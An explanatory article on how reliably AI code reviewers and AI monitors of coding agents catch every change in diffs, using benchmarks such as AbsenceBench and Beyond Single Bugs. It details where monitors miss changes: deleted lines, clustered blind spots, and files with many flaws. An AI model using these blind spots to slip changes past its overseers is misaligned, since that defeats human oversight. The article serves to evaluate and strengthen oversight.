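# How reliably AI reviewers catch every change in code diffs and configuration edits

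## What an AI reviewer of edits does, and what catching every change would require

In code review, someone other than the author reads a change to software before it takes effect. That reader used to be a colleague, but is increasingly an AI reviewer, a language model that reads an edit and comments on it, accepts it or rejects it. The edit may come from a person or from a coding agent, which is a language model with tools for opening files, changing them and running commands. An AI reviewer that oversees another AI agent is also called an AI monitor.

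Some plans for overseeing coding agents rely on AI reviewers because the agents write more code than people can read closely. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI, argues that a second model should check the agents' work because nobody can assume that the agents are trustworthy or correct. If no person also reads the edit, whatever the second model misses goes into the software.

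AI review of code is already common. By October 2025, OpenAI's reviewer was handling more than 100,000 proposed edits a day from outside the company. At Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, Claude writes more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster than expected* (June 2026). Anthropic's February 2026 sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 describes two layers of review for shared code, one by people and one by a Claude model instructed to look for common errors, obvious security holes and mismatches between a change's stated purpose and its actual effects. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a related system that reviews an agent's actions rather than its edits. In that system, a separate agent decides in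 the user's place whether to approve any step outside the coding agent's sandbox, the closed-off area where it normally works.

### Versions, diffs and pull requests

A version is the state of a set of files at one moment. Suppose that a program reads its settings from a file of five lines, and that someone saves a new version with a longer time limit and one line fewer. A diff is the computed list of lines added and removed between the two versions:

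```
--- settings.conf  (old)
+++ settings.conf  (new)
@@ -1,5 +1,4 @@
 host = files.example.org
-timeout = 30
+timeout = 60
 retries = 3
-verify_certificates = true
 log_level = info
```

A minus sign marks a line that only the old version has, and a plus sign marks a line that only the new one has. The other lines are context, which helps the reader find the place. GNU's *Comparing and Merging Files* (2023), the manual for a widely used diff program, calls a group of differing lines a hunk. In everyday use the word also covers the surrounding context, so the example has one hunk. In GNU's format, the row between the @ signs is the hunk's header and holds the line numbers in each file. Both GNU's program and Git, which most software projects use to track versions, show three lines of context on either side by default. If the two changes had been fifty lines apart, the diff would have had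 two hunks.

A pull request is a set of edits that its author submits for review before they are merged into a project. On the hosting site GitHub, a pull request has a description, a record of the discussion, the results of automated tests and a "Files changed" tab, which contains what GitHub's *About pull requests* calls "the diff that reviewers comment on". The edit above might arrive as a pull request titled "Raise timeout to 60 seconds", which would be true but would leave out the deleted line.

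The example is also a configuration edit, a change to a file that sets how software, networks, build systems or agents behave. Tiny configuration edits can have very large effects. On July 17, 2020, engineers at the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare wanted to move some traffic away from a congested router in Atlanta. The router had a rule that accepted the network routes on a certain list and gave them a preference of 200. The engineers should have switched off the whole rule, but the one line they changed switched off only the list, so the rule now applied to every route. Other locations gave their own local routes a preference of 100. Because routers prefer the higher number, traffic from across the company's private backbone went to Atlanta and overwhelmed the router. Traffic across the network fell by about 50%, and the outage lasted 27 minutes, according to Cloudflare (2020).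 The diff that the router printed showed the changed line and its position in the configuration, but not the actions that the rule would now take on every route, which were a few lines further down.

### Four steps in catching a change

Catching a change combines four tasks: listing the changed lines, considering each one, judging whether it is wrong or harmful, and reporting it.

An ordinary diff program does the listing, and it does so exactly for the text files it receives. The patch program can apply the resulting diff to the old file and reproduce the new one, which it could not do if a line were missing from the list. However, GNU's diff has options for ignoring changes in spacing, and such an option can hide a real change in a language such as Python, where indentation carries meaning. For binary files, such as images or compiled programs, it normally reports only that the two differ.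 There can also be more than one correct list. If a file with the lines a, b, c becomes c, b, a, the program may treat either b or c as unchanged and mark the other lines as changed, and either list rebuilds the new file. Listing changes doesn't require a language model, so the open question about AI reviewers concerns the other three steps.

It is harder to observe whether the reviewer takes each line into account. A language model receives the whole diff as text, but nothing guarantees that every line affects its answer. In reviewing the settings file, it might discuss the time limit and not mention the deleted line. Someone reading that review cannot tell whether the model missed the deletion or judged it harmless. Tests that would distinguish the two have become rare. *A Survey of Code Review Benchmarks and Evaluation Practices* (Khan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorted the datasets in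 99 papers from 2015 to 2025 by task. The category closest to this step, understanding and analyzing a change, had 14 datasets before language models became dominant in the field and has had one since. Nearly 60% of the newer datasets test peer review as a whole, including its comments and verdicts, so a poor score on one of them doesn't show which step failed.

Reviewers often need to read unchanged text to judge a changed line. *Route leak incident on January 22, 2026* (Herdes and Strickx, 2026) prints the diff behind Cloudflare's second outage of this sort. The diff deleted the same line from nine routing policies to stop a router in Miami from announcing the addresses of a data center in Bogotá. The list was complete and every deletion fitted the purpose. Herdes and Strickx write that the change "looks innocent at a glance", and a reviewer could have considered all nine deletions and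 still approved them. But the deleted line had kept each rule narrow. Without it, the rules matched every internal route, and for 25 minutes the router sent outside networks routes that it should not have advertised.

Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026) reached a similar view of human reviewers in *Trust-Calibrated Code Review*. After design workshops with 17 practitioners who review AI-written changes across several files, they concluded that reviewers face a problem of knowing how far to trust each part "rather than a diffing problem".

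Even a reviewer with sound judgment can fail to report a flaw, because developers tune reviewers to hold back. In their 2025 account, Trębacz and colleagues say that they deliberately gave up some real findings to reduce false alarms, because people bypass a noisy tool. They score each finding by multiplying the probability that it is correct by the loss it would prevent, then subtracting the effort of having a person check it and the probability that it is wrong times the harm of a false alarm. To use invented numbers, suppose a real flaw would waste 300 minutes, a check takes 10 and a false alarm wastes a further 20. A suspicion with a 20% chance of being right then scores 60 − 10 − 16 = 34 minutes, and the reviewer should report it. At 5% the score is 15 − 10 − 19 = −14, and the reviewer should not report it, although one in twenty of those suspicions is a real flaw. If the flaw would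 waste a hundred times as much time, the 5% suspicion is well worth reporting, so a setting that suits everyday bugs may be wrong for sabotage.

An AI reviewer can judge only the text its operators give it. Whether the deleted line in the settings file matters depends on what the program does when the line is absent. If the program checks certificates by default, the deletion changes nothing; otherwise, the program will now accept a connection from an impostor. That default is set in the program's code, which the diff does not contain. Trębacz and colleagues tested reviews with and without this wider context on recent changes to popular open-source projects, with people grading the comments. Given the diff alone, OpenAI's GPT-5 model found many serious problems but also raised many false alarms. With access to all the files in the project's repository and the ability to run code, it caught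 more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms. The developer was evaluating its own product, though the improvement is what one would expect. A diff also doesn't show behavior that the task required but the patch left out.

### Measuring a reviewer

Testers score a reviewer by comparing its reports with a list of real targets, the changes or flaws it should report. A miss is a real target that the reviewer fails to report. A false alarm is a report of a nonexistent problem or the rejection of an acceptable change. For example, an invented test might have four files with ten changed lines each, where ten of the forty lines contain a flaw.

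| File | Flaws | Caught | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 10 | 9 | 1 | 3 |

The catch rate, which many papers call recall, is the share of real targets that the reviewer reports. Here it reports 9 of 10, or 90%. Precision is the share of its reports that are correct, which is 9 of 12, or 75%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two (twice their product divided by their sum), which comes to 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1. The exact-set score is the share of files for which the reviewer reports every target and nothing else. Only file A qualifies, so the score is 25%. Some tests with planted flaws use this stricter measure.

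A reviewer that instead flagged all forty lines would have a catch rate of 100%, but its precision would be 25%, its F1 0.40 and its exact-set score zero. Similarly, a reviewer that rejects every pull request blocks all the good ones along with the bad. A catch rate therefore means little without the number of false alarms.

The problem is worse in real projects, where flaws are much rarer than one line in four. Suppose that one change in a thousand is harmful, and that a reviewer catches 99% of the harmful changes and wrongly flags 1% of the sound ones. Out of 100,000 changes, it will catch 99 of the 100 harmful ones and raise 999 false alarms, so about nine in ten of its reports will be wrong. Anthropic has faced a similar problem in practice. Besides its reviewer of pull requests, it runs a Claude model that looks for misaligned actions in its staff's use of Claude Code, the company's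 coding agent. That monitor flags on the order of 10,000 cases a week. A second model filters out the common false positives, a third step summarizes what remains, and a researcher reads the summaries and about 20 full transcripts. A real catch has to get through these steps before anyone acts on it.

An accurate catch rate requires a complete list of the flaws to be caught, which nobody has for real code. When Trębacz and colleagues measured their reviewer's catch rate on OpenAI's codebase, they used issues that an earlier AI reviewer had raised and people had confirmed. A flaw that both had overlooked was not on the list, so missing it again did not lower the measured catch rate. Testers can avoid this problem by planting flaws in the code, but planted flaws are less natural.

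### What "every" demands

A catch rate describes the average change. A promise to catch every change is about the worst moment in a whole edit, and the two come apart quickly as edits grow. If the reviewer catches each change with probability p, and each catch is independent of the others, then it catches all n of them with probability p multiplied by itself n times:

P(all n caught) = pⁿ

With p = 0.99, the chance of catching all of 10 changes is about 90%. For 100 changes it is about 37%, so the reviewer misses at least one change in nearly two out of three edits of that size. A 99% chance of catching all 100 requires p to be the hundredth root of 0.99, or about 0.9999, which is one miss in ten thousand changes. Heander and colleagues note that edits by agents typically contain more changes, over more files, than those that people write, which increases n.

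Treating misses as independent is a strong assumption, because they are likely to cluster. The nine deletions in Miami were the same mistake in nine places, and a reviewer that misjudged the first would probably have misjudged the rest. The effect of clustering depends on where the clusters fall. In each case below, each edit has 100 changes and the reviewer catches 99% of changes on average.

| How the misses fall | Chance of catching all 100 |
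|---|---|
| Independently | 37% |
| In blocks of ten changes, caught or missed together | 90% |
| On whole edits, caught or missed together | 99% |
| Only in the harder half of edits, where p is 0.98 | 57% |
| Always on the same one change in each edit | 0% |

When misses are concentrated in a few edits, the share of edits with no misses rises above 37%, but the reviews that fail miss many changes at once. The last row is worrying because the misses cluster on one kind of change rather than in particular edits. A reviewer with this fixed blind spot misses something in every edit, although its average is as good as that of the others. If the harmful changes happen to be of that kind, the reviewer will catch none of them, despite its 99% average.

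How much a second reviewer helps also depends on whether misses cluster. Two reviewers that each independently miss 1% of changes would together miss one in ten thousand, which is the rate required for 100 changes. If both miss the same changes, the second adds nothing. Two copies of one model are unlikely to miss changes independently, and the same may be true of a model and a reviewer built from it. OpenAI's coding agent and its reviewer share an underlying model, and Trębacz and colleagues found that the reviewer recovered known issues at a consistently lower rate in the agent's code than in code written by people. They suggest that the agent's code may be harder to check, and the result does not show whether shared blind spots also contribute.

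Proving a catch rate of 0.9999 would take a lot of testing. Anthropic tested its Claude Code monitor on several small sets of transcripts containing attacks, and it caught 91% of 187 in one set, 98% of 46 in another and all 37 in a third. The perfect score is weak evidence of a near-perfect catch rate, because a monitor with a true rate of 92% would catch all 37 about one time in twenty. To rule out a rate below 0.9999 with the same confidence, a tester would need roughly 30,000 independent cases without a miss.

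## AbsenceBench and the detection of deleted lines

An ordinary diff program lists every changed line, so an AI reviewer doesn't usually have to find the changes itself. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tests how well language models find deletions by reading. Each of 14 models received an original text and a copy with about a tenth of its lines deleted, and was asked to list the deleted lines. The models, all from the first half of 2025 or earlier, often could not do this without error, though a short program could. Most of the stronger models did far worse on code than on poems or numbers.

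### How the test works

The test has 4,302 cases of three kinds: poems, number sequences and pull requests. The poems have 100 to 1,000 lines. The number sequences have one number per line, in ascending, descending or random order. Fu and colleagues took the pull requests from 20 busy GitHub projects and kept those whose diffs had 10 to 200 changed lines. An average case, including both versions and the instructions, is about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads), which is short for these models.

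In the pull request cases, the model does not see old code and new code. It sees two diffs. The prompt describes a developer who has edited the project's commit history, the record of its saved versions, and wants to be sure that no change got lost on the way. Here is an invented case with ten changed lines, the fewest that the test allows. The original diff comes first:

```
 def fetch(url):
-    reply = get(url)
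-    data = reply.text
-    return data
+    check_address(url)
+    reply = get(url, timeout=60)
+    check_status(reply)
+    data = reply.text.strip()
+    check_size(data)
+    log(url, len(data))
+    return clean(data)
```

The second diff comes from after the developer's work on the history:

```
 def fetch(url):
-    reply = get(url)
-    data = reply.text
-    return data
+    check_address(url)
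+    reply = get(url, timeout=60)
+    check_status(reply)
+    data = reply.text.strip()
+    log(url, len(data))
+    return clean(data)
```

The right answer is only the line `+    check_size(data)`. Nothing in the second diff marks where it was. The missing line was an addition, so a team that merged the second diff would ship the program without its size check. If the missing line had begun with a minus sign, the merge would have kept code that the developer meant to remove.

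Fu and colleagues checked whether the model's answer contained an exact match for each deleted line, and scored the answers by F1, pooling the lines from all cases. A model that named both the `check_size` line and the `log` line here would have a catch rate of 100%, a precision of 50% and an F1 of 67%.

### The 2025 scores

Fu and colleagues ran two of the 14 models with and without a "thinking" mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering, so the results have 16 rows.

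| Model | Poems | Numbers | Pull requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (thinking) | 87.3 | 95.4 | 30.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (thinking) | 72.7 | 96.0 | 40.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.5 | 91.4 | 35.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.3 | 85.2 | 26.2 |
| o3-mini (thinking) | 65.0 | 78.1 | 38.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.3 | 57.5 | 36.2 |
| Grok 3 mini (thinking) | 40.7 | 56.3 | 36.4 |
| GPT-4o | 38.4 | 48.1 | 39.4 |
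| QwQ-32B (thinking) | 32.1 | 57.7 | 31.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 32.8 | 58.7 | 29.0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 30.2 | 45.0 | 31.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 25.3 | 37.7 | 28.7 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 19.0 | 45.4 | 26.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (thinking) | 38.7 | 29.5 | 23.1 |
| Qwen3 235B (thinking) | 26.1 | 18.5 | 24.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 4.9 | 21.9 | 17.3 |

*F1 in percent.*

The best score on pull requests was 40.0%, from a model that reached 96.0% on numbers. Pull request scores also varied surprisingly little between models. GPT-4o was far behind the leaders on poems and numbers but within a point of the top score on pull requests, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, which scored highest overall, was slightly below GPT-4.1 mini on pull requests. Small differences between these scores mean little, because Fu and colleagues did not repeat their runs to measure random variation. But if the pull request scores reflected only the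 skill of comparing two texts, they would probably follow the poem and number scores more closely.

Thinking raised the pull request scores of Claude and Gemini slightly, by between four and five points. The reasoning models' written reasoning was on average nearly three times as long as the document, and Fu and colleagues suspect that the models were trying to rebuild the original line by line.

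We can't tell from these scores how many deleted lines the models missed, because F1 combines misses and false alarms. An F1 of 40% could come from a model that caught only a quarter of the deleted lines and raised no false alarms, or from one that caught every deleted line but was wrong in three out of four reports. Those two models would be very different for a plan that depends on a reviewer missing nothing. In general, for an F1 score of F, the share of deleted lines caught can be anything from F/(2 − F) to 1.

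In a second experiment, Fu and colleagues gave three of the models documents with anything from none to half of the lines deleted. The models did worse on longer poems. Length accounted for 55% of the variation in scores on poems (R² = 0.55), 19% on numbers and only 8% on pull requests. None of these diffs had more than 200 changed lines, so length could still be a problem when reviewing larger ones.

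More surprisingly, the models scored worse when fewer lines were deleted, mainly in poems and numbers. Fu and colleagues suggest that when many lines are deleted, the gaps run together, so a model that finds the start of a long gap can copy lines from the original until it reaches one that wasn't deleted.

Part of the pattern may come from the scoring, though. Suppose a model always catches 80% of deletions and always raises five false alarms. Its F1 is 84% with 50 deletions but 70% with ten, although it finds the same share of them. Fu and colleagues' experiment does not separate the two explanations. Reviewers of real edits may well face the cases with few deletions, where scores are lowest, since a harmful edit may delete just one line.

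### Insertions and placeholders

To test whether deletions were the problem, Fu and colleagues also inserted lines into the copy, at the same rate, and asked three of the models which ones did not belong. In a further test, they replaced each deleted line with a placeholder, the words "missing line" in angle brackets. The pull request scores were as follows.

| Model | Lines deleted | Deleted, with a placeholder | Lines inserted |
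|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.7 | 64.9 | 97.1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 31.3 | 46.8 | 92.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 29.0 | 46.8 | 86.2 |

*F1 in percent.*

All three models scored about 99.5% on poems with inserted lines. Across both kinds of material, they averaged 57 points lower on deletions than on insertions.

That gap probably overstates how much harder deletions are to find than insertions. The inserted lines came from a Harry Potter dataset, and the prompt told the models to expect text about Harry Potter characters. A sentence about a wizard stands out in a code diff, so the models could find insertions without comparing the two versions, but they had to compare them to find deletions. A fairer test would insert plausible lines of code.

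The placeholders helped every model on every kind of material. Fu and colleagues tried a row of underscores as well as the "missing line" marker, and scores rose by a relative 35.7% on average across both markers, the three models and all the material. With the better marker, for instance, Claude's average rose from 66.9 to 83.3, a relative gain of 24.5%.

### The attention explanation

Fu and colleagues think that the difficulty comes from attention, the mechanism by which models of the Transformer design, the basis of most language models, relate one part of a text to another. To process a token, the model computes a list of numbers called a query. Each token that it can look at has a similar list called a key. The closer the match between the query q and a token's key k, the more weight that token gets:

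weight of token j = exp(q·kⱼ / √d) / Σᵢ exp(q·kᵢ / √d)

Here d is the length of the lists, and the sum runs over all the tokens in view. The weights add up to 1, and only tokens in the text can receive any. An inserted line has keys, so the model can attend to it directly, but a deleted line has none in the copy. On this account, the models have trouble detecting deletions because there is nothing at the gap to attend to, and a placeholder helps because it puts a key there.

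The placeholder result fits this account, but it also fits others, because marking each gap would help any reader, whether or not it used attention. The account also leaves out some evidence that is in the text. The deleted line still has keys in the original, and a deletion changes which lines are neighbors. In the example above, the line that computes `data` comes before `check_size` in one diff and before `log` in the other. A model could find the gap by comparing what follows each line in the two versions. That takes more steps than spotting an inserted line, so the task may be harder for attention but still possible. The scores above 95% that two models reached on numbers also suggest that it is possible.

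Even with every gap marked, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored only 64.9% on pull requests, against 87.4% on poems and 97.7% on numbers. Once a model knows where the gaps are, it mostly has to copy the right lines from the original, so something other than finding gaps must have lowered its score on code considerably. The exact matching may be one reason. Code is harder to copy exactly than the Harry Potter sentences were, because a line has indentation, punctuation and, in a diff, a leading plus or minus sign. A model that names the right line but changes any of these may get no credit for it.

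### Later results

AbsenceBench scores for newer models are hard to find. The leaderboard for *AbsenceBench: Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing* still lists only the original 14 models. Rerunning the test would not take much programming. In *Croissant Tasks*, Benjelloun, Martins Bianco and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent rebuild it twice, once from the paper and once from a structured description. The agent implemented all of the scoring correctly both times, with at most three prompts of human guidance per rebuild.

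*Diff-XYZ* (Glukhov, Bogomolov and colleagues, 2025) reports much better results for models comparing two versions of code. It uses 1,000 real single-file edits in five programming languages. In one task, the model received the old and new files and had to write the diff. GPT-4.1, which had scored 36.2% on AbsenceBench's pull requests, scored an F1 of 96% on the deleted lines, and Claude 4 Sonnet scored 95%.

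Differences between the two tests explain some of this. Only 2.2% of the edits in Diff-XYZ consist purely of deletions, while 81.5% both add and delete lines. In many of those edits, new text probably replaced the old text and so acted rather like a placeholder. Writing a diff also requires the model to go through the file in order, whereas AbsenceBench required only a list of the missing lines. The required format also mattered a great deal. When the instructions didn't describe the standard diff format, GPT-4.1 often used a different one, and its F1 on deleted lines was 41%.

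Even with these good scores, the models did not catch every change. When Glukhov and colleagues applied the models' diffs to the old files, the result matched the new file in 85% of cases for Claude 4 Sonnet and 76% for GPT-4.1. Most failures were diffs that could not be applied at all. A simpler format, in which the model gives each piece of old text and its replacement, raised both figures to about 95%.

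The comparison becomes harder still when an edit moves code around. Singhal, Bertsch and colleagues (2026), in *No More Free Lunch*, classify tasks by how the number of comparisons they require grows with the length of the text. If two versions have 100 lines each in the same order, a reader can check each line against its counterpart, which takes 100 comparisons. If the order is scrambled, any line might match any other, so there are up to 10,000 pairs to check. They trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on 22 tasks, one at a time. On the 12 tasks where comparisons grow in proportion to length, which include finding deletions in an ordered copy, its average score fell from 0.91 to 0.79 as the text grew from 2,000 to 32,000 tokens. On the ten where they grow faster, including a scrambled version of the deletion task, it fell from 0.85 to 0.51. These averages include other kinds of task, so they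 are only a rough guide to deletions, but they suggest that reading is a bad way to compare versions of a long file when functions have been rearranged.

### Reviewers that read a diff, two versions or one

AbsenceBench is less relevant to ordinary code review than its pull request scores might suggest, because a diff shows each deleted line. In the diff of the settings file from the previous section, the deleted line appears as `-verify_certificates = true`, and the model can attend to it like any other text.

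Another task in Diff-XYZ comes closer to this situation. Glukhov and colleagues gave models the new file and the diff and asked them to restore the old file, which requires reading every line with a minus sign and putting it back in the right place. With the format explained, GPT-4.1 restored the file exactly, apart from blank lines, in 95% of cases and Claude 4 Sonnet in 87%. So these models could generally read deletions in a diff when the task forced them to, which a review does not.

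The AbsenceBench result matters more for a reviewer that compares two versions by reading them. For example, after a pull request's author tidies up the commit history, a team might ask a model whether the pull request still contains everything they approved last week. AbsenceBench's prompt presents the same situation. The sensible course is to have a program compute the difference and give the model the result. A reviewer that can run commands, like the one Trębacz and colleagues tested, can do this itself, so the weakness matters only if the reviewer relies on reading instead.

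A reviewer that sees only the final file is in the worst position because it has no original to compare it with. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their test may overstate models' ability, since real users often don't supply both versions. They also used only the simplest kind of deletion, removing lines regardless of their meaning. They did not test whether models notice missing evidence, missing steps in an argument, or work that a coding agent never did.

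Later studies of this harder situation also found that models notice additions more readily than deletions. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), models reviewed 240 lists of answers to vocabulary questions without seeing the correct list. The models caught 71% to 86% of the wrong entries when the experimenters had added two to a list. When the experimenters had instead deleted two correct entries, two smaller models named only 10% and 15% of the deleted entries. The largest model named 38%, but it also proposed an average of more than five unnecessary additions to each list that was already complete.

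In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested AI reviewers of medical notes. Each reviewer received a consultation transcript and a note meant to summarize it. Fox and colleagues measured how often the reviewer scored a flawed note below its intact version, so guessing would give 0.5. Across eight reviewer designs, the figure was 0.79 to 0.94 for notes with added or altered facts and 0.50 to 0.63 for notes with deleted facts. They point out that placeholders would not help here, because putting them in the right places would require having already found the gaps.

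Detection did improve when the reviewer first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked the note for each one, instead of asking whether anything was missing. One prompt that worked this way flagged 37% of the notes with deleted facts and 6% of the intact notes, so it still missed most of the deletions. The equivalent for a configuration file would be a list of required settings to check one at a time, which works only for settings that someone has thought to include.

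The wording of the request can matter as much as the model. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), models looked for errors in written chains of reasoning, some of which had a step deleted. With a general prompt, they detected 31% of the deletions. A prompt that named the types of error to look for raised this to 79%, while the false alarm rate stayed at 20%. A prompt aimed specifically at deletions reached 90%, but it produced false alarms on half of the error-free chains.

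It is unclear whether human reviewers have the same weakness. In *Critical or Compliant?*, deleted steps were the hardest errors for both people and models. But Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which physicians caught facts deleted from medical notes about as often as other planted errors.

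## Planted flaws in one file, and how misses grow with their number and position

A reviewer that finds one flaw in a file may still miss others. Many tests can't measure this. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), for instance, tests AI reviewers on pull requests with one known defect each. In *Beyond Single Bugs*, Pushkar, Kumar and colleagues (2025) planted up to nine flaws in a file and asked five models to name them all. In C code, the best models named about 94% of flaws when a file had only one, but only about 46% when it had nine.

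### How the test works

Pushkar and colleagues took 1,000 source files in each of four languages (C, C++, JavaScript and Python) from a public collection of GitHub code. Each file was 7,500 to 10,000 tokens long. The flaws came from the 2024 list of the 25 most dangerous types of software weakness, published by MITRE, an American nonprofit. One example is SQL injection, where text an attacker types in becomes part of a database command.

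Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, first chose which of the 25 types of flaw could plausibly go into each file. It then rewrote the file to include one, three, five or nine of them. Its instructions were to keep the program working, make the flaws subtle and leave no comments revealing them.

Each of the five models then received one file at a time, with definitions of all 25 types. Under a prompt to "Identify ALL vulnerabilities", the model had to list the flaw types but not their locations. A file counts toward the exact-set score only if the model names every planted type and no others.

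### The results for C, C++ and JavaScript

These are the scores on C code for Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta. The third column is the catch rate multiplied by the number of flaws. The last column is the exact-set score Llama would get if it caught each flaw independently at that row's catch rate.

| Planted flaws | Catch rate | Flaws named per file | Exact-set score | Exact-set score if independent |
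|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.4% | 0.9 | 94.4% | 94.4% |
| 3 | 62.2% | 1.9 | 33.6% | 24.0% |
| 5 | 54.3% | 2.7 | 16.2% | 4.7% |
| 9 | 46.4% | 4.2 | 5.1% | 0.1% |

The catch rate falls most steeply as the number of flaws in a file rises from one to three. Llama found all nine flaws in 5.1% of the nine-flaw files, compared with the roughly 60% expected if it had caught each flaw as reliably as a lone one.

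That is still about fifty times the 0.1% expected if Llama found each flaw independently (0.464 to the ninth power). Always missing certain types of flaw would push the exact-set score below 0.1%, so the misses must cluster by file, with Llama naming nearly everything in some files and very little in others. Its average of 4.2 flaws out of nine is therefore a poor guide to how many it will find in any one file.

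The other models also did much worse with nine flaws than with one.

| Model | C | C++ | JavaScript | Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 94 → 46 | 82 → 45 | 93 → 43 | 51 → 59 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 95 → 45 | 90 → 41 | 96 → 41 | – |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 91 → 39 | 81 → 32 | 92 → 31 | 49 → 49 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 90 → 30 | 80 → 24 | 95 → 27 | 55 → 50 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 70 → 15 | 64 → 18 | 78 → 23 | 47 → 45 |

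*Catch rate in percent, with one planted flaw and with nine.*

When C, C++ or JavaScript files each contained nine flaws, no model gave a complete answer for more than 9% of the files. Qwen2.5-32B, which had planted the flaws, caught the fewest.

### The Python results

In Python, the trend partly reversed. Llama caught 51% of lone flaws, 40% when there were three, 51% when there were five and 59% when there were nine. Three other models also fell from one flaw to three and then recovered. Their exact-set scores with nine flaws, between 12% and 19%, were higher than in the other languages but still far below their scores with one. (The fifth model, Mistral, has no Python entry in the table because its published Python results repeat its C results in every figure, which must be a copying error.)

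Pushkar and colleagues suggest that several flaws together may trigger stronger associations in the model, or that models report flaws more readily in dense Python files, but they did not test either idea. It is also possible that many of the lone Python flaws were never in the files.

### Whether all the flaws were there

Pushkar and colleagues did not check that Qwen2.5-32B had planted every flaw it was asked to plant. If it left one out, the answer key still listed that flaw, so a reviewer that correctly did not report it was marked as missing it.

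This is a serious problem for a test of how misses grow with the number of flaws, because planting nine flaws in a long file is harder than planting one. If the model planted only five of the nine, a perfect reviewer would have a catch rate of 56%. Flaws that were never planted could also produce the clustering, since the model may have followed its instructions fully in some files and poorly in others.

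The scores for lone Python flaws look suspicious for this reason. Four models of quite different strength all caught between 47% and 55% of them, while their scores on lone C flaws ranged from 70% to 94%. We would see roughly these Python scores if about half of the lone Python flaws did not exist.

Flaws that were never actually planted can't explain the whole decline, though, because every model reviewed the same files and a missing flaw lowers all their scores alike. In C files with one flaw, GPT-4o-mini named 95% as many flaws as Llama did, but in files with nine, it named only 64% as many. GPT-4o-mini must therefore have missed a larger share of the real flaws as the number grew. How much of Llama's decline is real remains uncertain.

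There are other reasons to be cautious about these results. Precision was at or near 100% in most of them, and the models reported almost no flaw types that weren't on the answer key. That is surprising, because ordinary GitHub code has flaws of its own that a reviewer might report. The text and tables also disagree in places. For example, Qwen2.5-72B's catch rate on C files with nine flaws is 24% in the text but 38.6% in the table. The models are also old. Four of the five date from 2024, and the Mistral model dates from June 2025.

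### Count bias

Pushkar and colleagues attribute the misses to count bias. The term comes from research on multiple-choice questions with several right answers, where models often select the wrong number of answers. In code review, it means a tendency to report too few flaws.

On C code, Qwen2.5-32B came close to behaving like a reviewer that always stops after its first find. It named an average of 0.70 flaws in files with one flaw, 0.71 in files with three and 1.3 in files with nine. The stronger models did not stop at any fixed number. Llama's average rose from 0.9 to 4.2, much more slowly than the number of flaws.

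Pushkar and colleagues also measured the gap between the number of flaws planted and the number reported. This adds little because there were almost no false alarms, so the gap is the same as the miss rate. Neither measure shows whether a model stopped looking or went through the whole file and didn't recognize the other flaws.

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted five errors in each of 30 items: ten code modules, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. When the same model reviewed the items twice, only about 52% of the errors found in either review appeared in both. A single review therefore missed errors that the model could find on another try. That fits count bias, but random variation between runs would have the same effect.

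Two such reviews together found only 43% of the errors. Replacing the second with a review by a different model raised this to 57%. Two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest of the outside models, were not significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. The records also have problems. Song excluded one run because its findings might not have been unedited model output, and the remaining records from the same-model reviews don't include the raw output either.

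Newer Claude models gave similarly unstable reports in *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), a test by the security company Snyk that uses ten small JavaScript projects with 44 known flaws in total. The best Claude configuration found 81% of the flaws. Nearly half of the models' reports that weren't on the answer key appeared in only one of five identical scans. The answer key is the output of Snyk's own scanning tool, so some of those extra reports may be real flaws that the tool missed. Snyk also has an obvious interest in the comparison.

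### Several flaws and the models of 2026

Nobody seems to have rerun Pushkar and colleagues' test on current models. The closest study, *BuggyMLE* by Wu, Qiang and colleagues (2026), tests repair. They planted flaws in 22 projects that train machine learning models, then gave each project to a coding agent. The agent could open every file and run commands. It had the score the clean project should reach, but no description of the flaws.

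Unlike Pushkar and colleagues, they checked each planted flaw by adding it on its own to the clean project, running the project and measuring the effect on its test score. Nearly all the flaws in the final test did measurable damage. For a full repair, an agent had to fix all these flaws and bring the score back to at least 99% of its original level.

| Planted flaws | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
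|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.5% | 90.9% |
| 5 | 31.8% | 27.3% |
| 10 | 13.6% | 31.8% |
| 23 to 60 | 9.1% | 0.0% |

*Share of projects with a full repair.*

Each project counts for 4.5 percentage points, so the smaller differences could easily be chance. The projects in the last row are about twice as large, so that row doesn't separate the effect of project size from the effect of the number of flaws. But the drop from one flaw to five is large, and it appears in models released in September 2026.

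A full repair is similar to an exact-set score, since a single remaining flaw means failure. If Opus 5.5 had a fixed 80% chance of repairing each flaw, it would fully repair 33% of projects with five flaws and 11% of those with ten, which is close to its actual results. A fixed 80% chance can therefore account for the decline from five flaws to ten, but not the decline from one to five, because Opus 5.5 repaired 95.5% of lone flaws.

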